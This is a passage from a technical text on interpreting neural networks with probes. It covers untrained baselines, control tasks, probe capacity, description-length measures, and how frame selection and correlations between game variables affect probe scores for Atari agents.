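Other work confirms that random convolutional layers preserve much of the information in an image. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) reconstructed recognisable images from the activations of an untrained VGG, a standard image network. These reconstructions looked better than those from the trained version, which fits the idea that training discards detail. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reviews a proof that random filters roughly preserve the distances between images, so images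 that differ more tend to have activations that differ more.

Researchers have used this property in reinforcement learning. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with no reward from the game, rewarding them instead for reaching screens whose features they failed to predict. The agents outscored random play in 70 per cent of the Atari games with features from a fixed random network, and in 75 per cent with learned features. Burda and colleagues suggest that random features work where the visuals are simple enough for them to preserve the important information, such as in Atari games. *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (2021) similarly uses distances between random features to estimate how new a game state is.

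The untrained network is a much weaker baseline on complicated images and in deep networks. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) fixed the first few layers of an image classifier at random weights and trained the rest on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Performance fell quickly with one or two random layers and was close to chance with three or more. A high score for an untrained network in Atari is therefore partly due to Atari itself, so researchers have to measure the baseline again for each new environment and architecture.

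### Reading a table of baselines for IRIS and DIAMOND

Zhang probes two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND. IRIS has a tokenizer, which turns each 64 × 64 screen into 16 symbols from a vocabulary of 512, and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which predicts the symbols to come. DIAMOND generates the next screen by removing noise from a picture in steps. Its network narrows to a bottleneck and widens again. Zhang fitted ridge regressions to 10,000 frames per game with five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the frames serves once as the test set. For Breakout, the paper gives these R² values, with the best layer of each world model:

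| Representation | Ball x | Ball y | Paddle x | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

The two columns on the right contain the highest scores but are the least informative. A linear probe on the pixels already recovers the paddle's position and the game score almost perfectly, so the same result on IRIS or DIAMOND shows nothing about what either model learned.

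For the ball's x position, IRIS scores far higher than the pixels (0.85 against −1.31), but the tokenizer alone reaches 0.83. The transformer layers, which do the predicting, add only 0.02. Zhang interprets this to mean that the tokenizer handles positions and the transformer handles change over time. That may be right, but probes on single frames cannot test it. The tokenizer is also a trained network, so its score could come from training or from its architecture. Probing an untrained tokenizer would separate the two.

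The random-model row should help with this, but its values are strange. Zhang concludes from the three control rows that both world models far outperform the baselines. The following diagnosis is an inference from the published numbers, not Zhang's.

With shuffled labels there is nothing to find, so a sensible probe should end up close to a constant guess, with an R² near 0. A value of −0.5 means that the probe fitted noise in the training frames and carried it over to the test frames. For a regression without a penalty, d inputs and n training frames, the expected score on meaningless labels is roughly

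R² ≈ −d / (n − d − 1)

Each round of the cross-validation trains on 8,000 frames. With 256 inputs, the formula gives about −0.03. Reaching −0.5 requires about 2,700 inputs, or more if the penalty has any effect. A 64 × 64 screen has 4,096 values even in greyscale, so this much overfitting can easily occur. The fixed penalty of 1 was probably too small for at least some of these representations.

The random model does even worse, and almost equally badly on all four variables. If its activations preserved a reasonable part of the screen, the paddle and the score should be far easier to decode than the ball, as they are from the pixels. Either the activations hardly depend on the screen, or the probe failed to fit them. In both cases, we can infer little from this row about how well a well-fitted probe could decode these variables from an untrained IRIS or DIAMOND. The untrained network tested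 by Anand and colleagues reaches an F1 of 0.51 in Breakout, against 0.17 for guessing, although the network and the metric are both different.

A linear probe could read the ball's x position from the pixels while the ball is in the open space between the bricks and the paddle, just as it could read the ball's height in Pong. The pixel score of −1.31 for ball x shows only that the fitted probe missed this solution. The difference of 2.16 between this score and IRIS's 0.85 is not a useful measure of gain, because a constant guess would have scored 0. IRIS beats a constant guess by 0.85, but how far it beats a properly fitted pixel probe is unknown.

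DIAMOND's layers also show that a linear probe can score poorly even when a layer contains the information. The probe's R² for the ball's x position is negative in the early layers, 0.78 in the last stage before the bottleneck, and 0.81 at the bottleneck. The bottleneck receives the screen through those early layers, so they must already contain the information. In a later layer, the linear probe scores −0.27 while a small nonlinear probe scores 0.91.

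In Pong the scores for ball position are even higher, about 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND. But these scores cannot show that training helped, because the table of baselines covers only Breakout and Pong's ball is in principle easy to read from the pixels.

### Reporting what training added

The most useful report gives the trained score, the untrained score, the observation baseline and the ceiling for each variable, all on the same frames and in the same metric. The researcher should choose the penalty separately for each representation on held-out data, since a penalty that works well for one can make the probe perform badly on another. If the trained score comes from the best of twelve layers, the untrained score should too, because taking the highest of twelve scores can raise the result by chance.

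From these numbers a reader can work out the gain from training and the share of the available room that it fills:

share = (trained − untrained) / (supervised − untrained)

ST-DIM's gain over the untrained network is larger on small objects (0.32) than on the score and display variables (0.29), but small objects also had more room for improvement (0.47 compared with 0.33). ST-DIM therefore achieves a smaller share of the possible gain on small objects, 0.68 compared with 0.88. This share becomes unstable when the untrained network is already close to the ceiling, which is a good reason to report the raw scores as well.

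A single untrained network is only one random draw, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish, proposes a statistical test that compares the trained network with many random ones. If the trained network beats all B random networks, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 draws are enough for a p-value below 0.05. The paper also suggests other comparisons, such as randomising only some blocks of the network or using partly trained checkpoints, which can show where or when a property became readable.

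A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, show how much an untrained baseline can change a conclusion. They probed a policy trained with a reward to build drug-like molecules step by step. A linear probe predicted a molecule's drug-likeness with an R² of 0.586, and with random labels the probes fell to chance, so memorisation did not explain the result. However, the same probes on an untrained network with the same architecture scored 0.581 on drug-likeness and came within 0.036 of the trained policy on every property tested. They used only one random initialisation, but a gap of 0.005 is unlikely to become important with more.

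A S and colleagues conclude that training accomplished something their probes cannot detect, since the trained policy produces high-reward molecules and the untrained one cannot. A gain of zero means that training did not make the probed variable easier to read linearly. The policy may still use the variable and may have learned a great deal about other things.

Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's can also hide the network's contribution when the two succeed on different cases. Suppose a probe on the pixels of Breakout identifies the ball's position in the 80 per cent of frames where the ball is in open space, and a probe on the network identifies it only in the other 20 per cent, where the ball is among the bricks. The difference in accuracy is 0.20 − 0.80, or −0.60, which makes the network look useless even though its probe succeeds in all the frames where the pixel probe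 fails.

*Conditional probing* avoids this by giving the probe both the baseline and the representation, and counting only the improvement over the baseline alone. In the Breakout example, that improvement could be as high as 0.20. ELMo is a language model with two layers above its word vectors. When measured by subtracting the word-vector score, the first layer has 0.04 bits more information about parts of speech than the second. Giving the probe the word vectors along with each layer reduces the difference to 0.02 bits, because some of the information the second layer seemed to have lost was still available in the word vectors.

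## How much of the score the probe itself can supply

A probe learns from labelled examples, so part of its score may reflect its own learning rather than what the agent encodes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) ask whether a high score means that the representation encodes the property or that the probe has just learned the task. If the activations preserve the whole input, a strong enough probe with enough data can learn from them anything that the input determines. For example, a large network trained on a Pong agent's activations could learn to find the ball much as it would learn from the screen. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

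A probe could score well by memorising the right answers for particular inputs, or by computing the property from other information in the activations. Testing on new data is a good but incomplete check for memorising. It doesn't detect computing, because a rule the probe has learned also works on new frames.

### How many labels a linear classifier can fit

For linear classifiers, a counting theorem usually credited to the information theorist Thomas Cover says exactly how much they can memorise. Take p points, each described by N numbers, and label each point A or B. There are 2^p ways to do this. A linear classifier without a constant term can reproduce

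C(p, N) = 2 Σ (p − 1 choose k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, N − 1

of them, provided that the points are in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. A constant term acts like one more input that always equals 1, so a probe with d activations and a constant has N = d + 1.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Each labelling that the classifier could fit before the new point arrived gives at least one that it can fit afterwards, since the new point must fall on one side of the boundary or the other. It gives two if some boundary that fits the old points passes exactly through the new one, because a tiny shift then puts the new point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so there are C(p, N − 1) labellings of this kind, and

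C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

A linear probe with d inputs and a constant can fit every two-way labelling of d + 1 points and exactly half of the labellings of 2(d + 1) points. For example, when d = 2, a straight line on a sheet of paper can produce all 8 labellings of three points, 14 of the 16 labellings of four, and 32 of the 64 labellings of six.

A linear probe on the 256 activations of the Atari encoder can fit every two-class labelling of 257 points in general position, and half the labellings of 514. The share it can fit drops abruptly, from 99.9 per cent at 450 points to about 0.02 per cent at 600. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, describes this limit as a capacity of two random patterns per adjustable weight.

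A researcher who trained a probe on 400 frames and scored it on the same frames could therefore get a perfect result for a meaningless two-valued variable. Anand and colleagues train on 35,000 frames. There are 2^35,000 ways to assign two labels to that many frames, and a linear classifier on 256 activations can fit at most about 2^2,180 of them perfectly. If the labels were coin flips, a least-squares fit would get about 53 per cent of the training frames right and 50 per cent of new ones.

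Cover also asked when a perfect fit to the training labels determines the label of a new point. A new point is ambiguous if some classifiers that fit the training labels would label it A and others would label it B. With 256 inputs and 514 training points, Cover's formula gives about a 93 per cent chance that a new point is ambiguous, averaged over all the labellings that the classifier can fit. With 35,000 training points, the chance is below 1 per cent.

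So far, every frame has counted as a separate point, which may overstate the number of distinct points in a video game. Suppose the 35,000 frames showed only 500 different situations, and the network gave the same activations each time a situation came back. The probe could then fit about 73 per cent of all two-way labellings of those 500 points. If it had memorised the labels, it would also score well on new frames from the same situations. Anand and colleagues remove test frames that duplicate a training frame, but two frames can differ by a few pixels and still show effectively the same situation.

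### Control tasks and selectivity

Words recur in the same way, so a probe for parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) could do well on new sentences by memorising the usual answer for each word. Hewitt and Liang measured how well probes can do this with a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags. A word keeps its tag wherever it appears, whatever its role in the sentence, so the probe can succeed only by identifying the word from its activations and recalling the tag. Its score can hardly exceed the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus some lucky guesses on the rest.

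Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the first layer of ELMo above the word vectors, using about 40,000 sentences. One type was linear and another was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with a layer of nonlinear hidden units. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
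|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 weighted sums | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random ones. So it is much better at memorising, which could easily account for its tiny lead on the real task. But the linear probe also memorises a good deal, getting 71.2 per cent of the random tags right, probably because a limited number of common words make up most of any text.

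Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not improve selectivity, which fell from 4.5 to 4.1.

The choice is harder when the nonlinear probe is clearly more accurate. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to identify the word on which each word depends grammatically. The closest equivalent of a linear probe scored 89.0 per cent and an MLP scored 92.3, but the MLP scored 93.0 on the control task. They conclude that some information about sentence structure is not available to the simpler probe, and they recommend an MLP tuned for selectivity in such cases.

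A probe that can memorise does not have to do so when an easier rule is available, so selectivity does not show how much of the real-task score came from memorisation. A control accuracy of 71.2, for example, does not mean that the probe memorised 71.2 of its 97.2 points on the real task.

### A control task for a game

The method works only if the same items appear in both the training and test data. If a researcher gave each Atari frame its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new frames, however much it had memorised. Every probe would score at chance on the random labels, so selectivity would equal accuracy on the real labels minus chance. The shuffled labels in Zhang's table for Breakout have the same limitation, so researchers can use them to detect a badly fitted probe but not to show that one well-fitted probe memorises better than another.

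A proper equivalent for Montezuma's Revenge might work as follows. Suppose the frames cover five rooms, and the researcher divides each room into a 10-by-10 grid, which gives 500 cells in all. The real variable is whether the figure is carrying a key. For the control task, the researcher randomly assigns "key" or "no key" to each cell, with the same frequencies as in the real data, and gives that label to every frame in which the figure stands in that cell. A probe can predict the label on a new frame only by identifying the figure's location and applying what it learned about that location in training.

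A linear probe might score 0.93 on the real variable and 0.70 on the control task, while an MLP scores 0.94 and 0.92. The MLP's lead of 0.01 on the real variable would be weak evidence that the activations contain something the linear probe missed, because the MLP is far better at learning arbitrary labels for places. Memorising places could also help a probe predict the real variable if the figure usually picks up the key in one room and uses it in another.

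A weak point of this design is that a researcher could get high or low selectivity just by resizing the grid cells. With one cell per room, almost any probe could learn the five labels. With cells one pixel wide, many test positions would never have occurred in training, and control accuracy would fall towards chance. It would therefore be sensible to report selectivity for several cell sizes. This problem doesn't arise with words, because the vocabulary already divides text into items. But Belinkov notes that even in language research, it is less clear how to build control tasks for properties of whole sentences.

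### The case for the strongest probe

Hewitt and Liang ask whether a probe finds a property in the network's representation or learns the task itself. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because their own definition of probing does not distinguish the two. They also object to control tasks. The best possible probe for the random tags has no trained weights. It looks up each word's tag in the training data and guesses the most frequent tag for any word it has not seen. Selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise this skill, since memorising words is part of knowing a language. But probing is supposed to measure what the network has learned. If the probe has to learn from the labels which words are nouns, its success is weak evidence that the network had already learned this.

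Their alternative keeps the true labels and simplifies the representation. A control function c turns the activations h into something that contains less, and the gain is the information lost on the way:

G = I(S; h) − I(S; c(h)) = H(S | c(h)) − H(S | h)

In the experiments, the function c discards the sentence and keeps only the word. For English parts of speech, the best probes left 0.39 bits of uncertainty given the word's fastText vector and 0.23 bits given its BERT vector. The gain from using BERT is 0.16 bits, or 4.4 per cent of the original 3.61 bits of uncertainty. For the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on context, the gain is 0.55 bits, or 12 per cent.

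In the Montezuma example, c could reduce the activations to the figure's room and cell. A positive gain would then mean that the activations contain more information about the key than the figure's location does. The strongest available probe gives the tightest estimate of both terms. The estimated gain can be negative even though the true gain cannot, as in the Turkish comparison between BERT and fastText.

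The argument for strong probes is sound when the goal is to learn whether the activations contain the information at all. That is rarely the interesting question for a Pong network that sees the whole screen, because even random weights may preserve the ball's position.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both a probe's score and the effort needed to achieve it. In their setup, Alice knows the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A trained probe shortens the message because Bob can use its predictions, so Alice has to send only the information they leave uncertain. But Bob doesn't start with the probe, so the message length must also account for it.

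In the online version, Alice and Bob build the probe together as the labels arrive. They divide the n frames into blocks that end at frames t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n. Alice sends the first block without any help, at log₂ K bits per label for a variable with K values. Both of them train a probe on that block, Alice uses it to encode the second block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total length is

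L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1

where pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first tᵢ frames. A probe that learns from few examples produces a short code. Suppose two representations of 35,000 frames both allow a probe to reach a loss of 0.1 bits per frame on a two-valued variable. With one of them the probe needs 1,000 frames to get there, and with the other it needs 20,000. If each earlier frame costs a full bit, the codes are 4,400 and 21,500 bits long, although the final accuracy could be identical.

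The variational version charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[ Σ log₂ p_θ(y | h) ]

Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a distribution α over possible probe weights θ, and training produces a distribution β. The first term is the number of bits needed to move from α to β, and the second is the number needed to send the labels given the resulting probe. Unneeded hidden units add bits, so training removes them.

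Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with an MLP that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each cell gives the real task first and the control task second:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (per cent) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, because a word always has the same random tag, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb. But the code for the random tags is far longer, since the probe has to learn them word by word. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the random tags in eight cases, but their code was never shorter than the code for the real tags.

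Code length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In a related experiment, randomising ELMo's layers above the word vectors lowered first-layer accuracy from 97.8 to 95.7 per cent and lengthened the online code from 192 to 294 kilobits. The comparison with an untrained network is still necessary, because code length also depends on the number of examples and the kind of probe.

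### Limits on what the probe receives

Researchers can also restrict the probe's inputs. A part-of-speech probe usually gets only one word's vector, so the network must have put any information about neighbouring words into that vector. The equivalent for a game is to give the probe the activations from a single step. Given activations from two successive steps, even a linear probe could compute a velocity that neither set contained.

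A tighter restriction is to split the probe's weight matrix into two thinner ones, so that the probe can use only a few weighted sums of the activations. In Hewitt and Liang's results, ten such sums were enough to reach the 97.0 per cent. Cutting the number of training sentences also raised selectivity for parts of speech, but lowered accuracy on the harder grammatical task.

### Do the controls measure the probe?

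In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested the assumption that control accuracy reflects only the probe. They ran a control task on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. The linear probe's control accuracy was 48.75 per cent on the trained model and 35.76 per cent on the random one, while an MLP probe's was 69.58 and 45.71 per cent. The probes were the same, so control accuracy must also depend on how easily a probe can identify words from the activations.

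Hewitt and Liang's results for ELMo show the same dependence in the opposite direction. Their linear probe scores 75.7 per cent on the control task with untrained layers, 71.2 with the trained first layer and 65.2 with the second. The untrained version keeps ELMo's trained word vectors and randomises only the layers after them, so word identity probably survives better there than in a fully random GPT-2. The trained second layer has higher selectivity than the first (31.4 against 26.0) but slightly lower accuracy on real tags (96.6 against 97.2). Hewitt and Liang suggest, plausibly, that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from easier access to word identity. The second layer's higher selectivity does not show that it represents parts of speech better, because making words harder to identify would also raise selectivity.

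Li and colleagues also compared the probes with prompting, which trains a sequence of input vectors to make GPT-2 itself produce the tag. On the random model, prompting scored 13.14 per cent on real tags, compared with 12.58 per cent for always guessing the most frequent tag and 47.89 per cent for the MLP. By that test, prompting learns the least on its own, but it also has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, at 19.80 points against 24.43 for the MLP and 40.81 for the linear probe. The rankings may differ because the prompt acts on the whole network rather than reading a fixed set of activations.

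Zhu and Rudzicz show that if researchers measure selectivity in cross-entropy instead of accuracy, its error as an estimate of information has almost the same form as the error of the rival measure, Pimentel and colleagues' gain. Each error is the difference between two divergences, one for the real probe and one for the control. When Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by both criteria, the rank correlations were only 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. These correlations are too low to support their claim that the rankings highly agree. They call the result strong because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy gives correlations just as low, but that mainly shows how unstable all of these rankings are.

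The derivation also assumes that the random labels are independent of the representation. This is false in Hewitt and Liang's design, because the word determines the label and the activations largely identify the word. If the labels were independent, no probe could have reached 92.8 per cent.

### What choosing a linear probe settles

If a linear probe detects on new and varied frames that the paddle is level with the ball, something before the probe must have compared their positions, because a linear probe cannot. If an MLP gets the same score, either the network or the probe could have made the comparison. This is the best reason to prefer linear probes, and it has little to do with their size. A 256-way linear probe on the encoder's 3,456 convolutional outputs has 884,992 parameters, while an MLP with ten hidden units on the 256 activations in h has 5,386.

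A linear probe can still memorise recurring situations or predict the ball's height from the paddle's. It cannot show whether the nonlinear step came from training or from the architecture.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), recommends using simple probes unless there is a good reason for more complexity, running control tasks, and comparing results with those from random representations. Belinkov describes a proposal by Pimentel and colleagues to report the trade-off between accuracy and complexity over a range of probes. For an Atari agent, researchers could fit a linear probe and MLPs of several sizes to the same frames, each with its own control task, and repeat the fits with 350 and 3,500 training frames. If a linear probe with ten weighted sums, fitted to a few hundred frames, gets nearly the full score on new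 situations, it cannot have supplied much of that score by memorising.

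## How the choice of frames and labels changes the score

Two researchers can correctly fit the same kind of probe to the same frozen network and still report very different scores because they recorded different games. In reinforcement learning, the policy determines which screens appear. For example, a player who misses every ball produces no frames of long rallies. A probe score therefore depends on both the representation and the visitation distribution, which is how often each game state occurs in the data.

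The choice of frames changes R² because R² is 1 minus the probe's mean squared error divided by the label's variance, and both depend on the frames. In the earlier example, errors of about 10 pixels gave an R² of 0.94 when the ball's position had a standard deviation of 40 pixels. If another player keeps the ball near the middle of the screen, so that the standard deviation is 15 pixels, the same errors give an R² of 1 − 100/225, or 0.56.

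### Random play and skilled play on the Atari benchmark

Anand and colleagues ran their benchmark on frames from random play and again on frames from the trained PPO agents. These are the F1 scores:

| Encoder | All games, random play | All games, PPO play | Breakout, random play | Breakout, PPO play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Untrained | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
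| VAE | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| ST-DIM | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Supervised | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

ST-DIM's drop from 0.68 to 0.62 may be only partly due to the change in the probe's data. Encoders also learn from frames, and Anand and colleagues do not state whether they retrained ST-DIM on the PPO agents' games. If they did, the features changed along with the frames used to probe them.

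The untrained network has no training data, so its drop from 0.44 to 0.38, and from 0.51 to 0.34 in Breakout, must come from the frames, apart from any chance difference between random draws of weights. ST-DIM scores 0.24 higher than the untrained network on both kinds of play. On average, the variables were harder to read from the PPO agents' frames, but the gain from training stayed about the same.

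The results for individual games fit the idea that skilled play produces more varied situations. In five games (Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye, Tennis and Venture), the PPO agent's average reward was zero or negative. ST-DIM's score never fell by more than 0.02 in these games, and in Pitfall it rose from 0.60 to 0.74. It fell in 13 of the other 17 games, by as much as 0.25 in Q*bert. But five games is a small sample, and the rise in Pitfall shows that changing the player can also make the test easier.

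The two runs may average over different variables, because the entropy cut-off depends on the frames. The PPO agent's average reward in Pong was 21, the maximum, so it won every game 21 to 0. If the recorded games also ended 21 to 0, the opponent's score never changed and the cut-off removed it. In Breakout, a random player leaves most of the wall standing, so many block variables hardly vary. An agent that averages 580 points clears most of the blocks, so more of these variables probably pass the cut-off.

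### When the paddle stands in for the ball

An earlier example described a Pong network that keeps the paddle's height and discards the ball's. How well a probe for the ball does on this network depends only on the correlation between the two heights. Let b and p be the heights of the ball and the paddle, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and suppose that a good player keeps their correlation ρ at 0.95. The best linear guess of b is 0.95p, and the part of b that it misses has variance 1 − ρ². So

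R² = 1 − (1 − ρ²) = ρ² = 0.95² ≈ 0.90

If the ball's height has a standard deviation of 40 pixels, the typical error is about 12 pixels. Most readers would take this as good evidence that the network encodes the ball.

Now suppose the paddle moves at random, with the same average and spread as before. A new probe fitted to these frames has an R² of 0, because the paddle's height no longer predicts the ball's. The old probe has an R² of −0.90 on the same frames, because the guess 0.95p now adds error.

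Keeping the old probe can underestimate how well a network encodes the ball's height. For example, a second network might contain the paddle's height and a noisy copy of the ball's height, where the noise has a quarter of the ball's variance. A probe using only this copy could reach an R² of 0.80. On the good player's frames, however, the paddle's height predicts the ball's height more precisely than the noisy copy does, so the best probe gives the paddle a weight of 0.68 and the copy only 0.28.

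| Network contains | Good player's frames | Random paddle, old probe | Random paddle, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle only | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0.00 |
| Paddle and noisy ball | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

On the good player's frames, the probe scores for the two networks differ by only 0.03, and the old probe fails on both networks once the paddle moves at random. Only refitting the probe on the new frames clearly shows that the second network has usable information about the ball. The old probe's failure does show that its weight vector did not isolate information about the ball, which matters to anyone who plans to change the activations along that vector.

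### Breaking the correlation

The simplest remedy is to record frames from another player's games. In Allchin's study of hidden automata, ten tasks met the recovery threshold on the agent's own play but not on random play. Random play only partly solves the problem in Pong. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball whoever controls the other paddle, so a network that encoded only the opponent's vertical position could still pass the test. A random player also loses the ball quickly, so the frames include few long rallies.

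If training never produced a screen with the paddle far from the ball, a poor score on such off-policy frames might reflect how unusual they are, not what the network does in ordinary play. This is a reason to prefer mild disturbances. The researcher could let the trained agent play and take over the paddle for a second at random moments, so that the rest of the screen stays similar to those in training. The random actions that Anand and colleagues add to their PPO agents' play have a similar effect, though a single random action moves the paddle only a little.

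Another option is to keep the original recording but give rare combinations more weight, so that every pairing of ball height and paddle height counts equally. With a correlation of 0.95 and bell-shaped distributions, the two heights differ by more than one standard deviation in only 0.16 per cent of frames, or about 55 out of 35,000. Those frames may come from a handful of missed balls, and weighting them heavily would make the score depend on those few moments.

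Editing the game itself gives much better control. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that lists the objects on an Atari screen and lets the user write values into the console's memory. A researcher can hold the paddle still, place the ball at each height in turn, and run the emulator briefly so that it redraws the screen. The paddle's position then cannot help the probe. The main risk is creating states that the game could never reach. An agent that has memory or receives several frames at once also needs a consistent history, so the researcher should run the game for a few steps after each edit before saving activations.

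### Testing on combinations absent from training

A researcher can also withhold some combinations when fitting the probe. In Pong, the researcher could fit it on frames where the ball and paddle are close together and test it on frames where they are far apart. Several recent studies outside games have run such tests, and their results vary widely.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used synthetic data in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. Each example has many variables, but only a few are active, with values between 0 and 1. Each active variable adds its own direction to the activations, scaled by its value, and there are more variables than activations. The probe has to detect whether the first variable, z₁, exceeds 0.5. In training, z₁ appears only with variables from one half of the list, and in testing only with variables from the other half.

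Their smallest case has three variables and two activations. If the three directions are evenly spaced around a circle, the activations are

h = z₁(2, 0) + z₂(−0.50, 0.87) + z₃(−0.50, −0.87)

Training includes z₁ with z₂, and z₂ with z₃, but never z₁ with z₃. To read z₁ correctly when z₂ is present, the probe must ignore the direction of z₂. That requirement fixes its weights at 0.50 and 0.29, and its output is then

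ẑ₁ = z₁ − z₃/2

This works perfectly on the training data. Whenever z₃ is active there, z₁ is zero, so the output is never above 0.5 and the probe correctly predicts "no". On the new combination, z₁ = 0.7 and z₃ = 0.6 give an output of 0.4, and the probe wrongly predicts "no". If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe misses half of the cases where z₁ exceeds 0.5, so its accuracy falls from 100 to 75 per cent.

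In larger experiments with up to 500 variables, a linear probe had an accuracy of 0.83 on new combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared it with sparse coding, which tries to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions. Sparse coding scored 0.92 when it learned the directions from data and about 0.97 when given the true ones. In a harder setting, with 100 variables, ten active at a time, and 47 activations, the linear probe scored 0.68 and learned sparse coding 0.88. The activations therefore contained information about z₁ that the linear probe missed. With thousands of variables, though, learned sparse coding did worse than the probe because it failed to find the right directions.

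These results show what can happen but don't estimate how often it does. Barin-Pacela and colleagues withheld no combinations when they tested real language models, and on one of those models the two methods averaged 95.8 and 95.6 per cent. Pong has only six labelled variables and the encoder has 256 activations, so the variables need not overlap in this way. For a Pong agent, the correlation between ball and paddle is probably a bigger problem.

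In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) found almost no loss in R² on new combinations of two properties' values. They probed image networks on three collections of simple rendered pictures, withholding half of the combinations. For one network, DINOv3, the usual R² was 0.42, 0.96 and 0.85 on the three collections, and on the withheld combinations it was 0.42, 0.95 and 0.85.

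The choice of combinations to withhold explains at least part of the difference. The combinations were withheld in a checkerboard pattern, so almost every missing one has close neighbours in the training data, and the two properties remain nearly uncorrelated. A test for a shortcut has to withhold the combinations on which the shortcut fails. In Pong, a checkerboard would still leave plenty of training frames with the ball far from the paddle, so the probe would be unlikely to learn to rely on the paddle.

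Kutluozen and colleagues also drew the same layouts of people and animals in two visual styles, then fitted probes on one style and tested them on the other. The average correlation between predicted and true object positions was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles. In a game, the equivalent would be to change the sprites' colours.

The choice of metric matters especially in transfer tests like this one. With another set of activations from the same network, the correlations across styles were 0.38 in one direction and 0.53 in the other, but R² fell as low as −58.8 because the activations had a different scale in the new style. After Kutluozen and colleagues rescaled the probe's output using half of the new pictures, R² was 0.16 and 0.31, so the probe's directions still partly worked in the new style even though its unscaled predictions were useless.

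A probe's score on unseen combinations of properties depends on both the network and the variety of the probe's training data. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026), linear probes trained on 10 per cent of all combinations did better on unseen ones when the network's activations were closer to a sum of separate contributions, one for each property. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) used nonlinear probes, and every pretrained model improved as the training combinations became more diverse. A poor score on unseen combinations may therefore mean that the probe was trained on too few combinations, so researchers should report how many they used.

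### Neighbouring frames

Even if the player is well chosen, a careless split between training and test frames can inflate the probe's accuracy. In Anand and colleagues' setup, the agent picks an action once every four frames, so a console running at 60 frames per second produces about 15 observations per second. Pong's score can stay the same through dozens of similar observations. If the researcher shuffles the observations and uses 70 per cent for training, about 91 per cent of the test observations have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. The probe can then predict the game score by recognising the rally, without any general way of reading the digits. Removing exact duplicates does not solve this, because near-duplicates remain.

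The standard solution is to split by episode, so that all the frames from one game go into either the training set or the test set. Allchin uses 70 per cent of the episodes for training and 30 per cent for testing. A researcher could measure how much leakage a shuffled split would cause by giving every episode a random label and training a probe to predict it. The probe should score at chance when the split is by episode, and any score reliably above chance on shuffled frames comes from recognising the episode.

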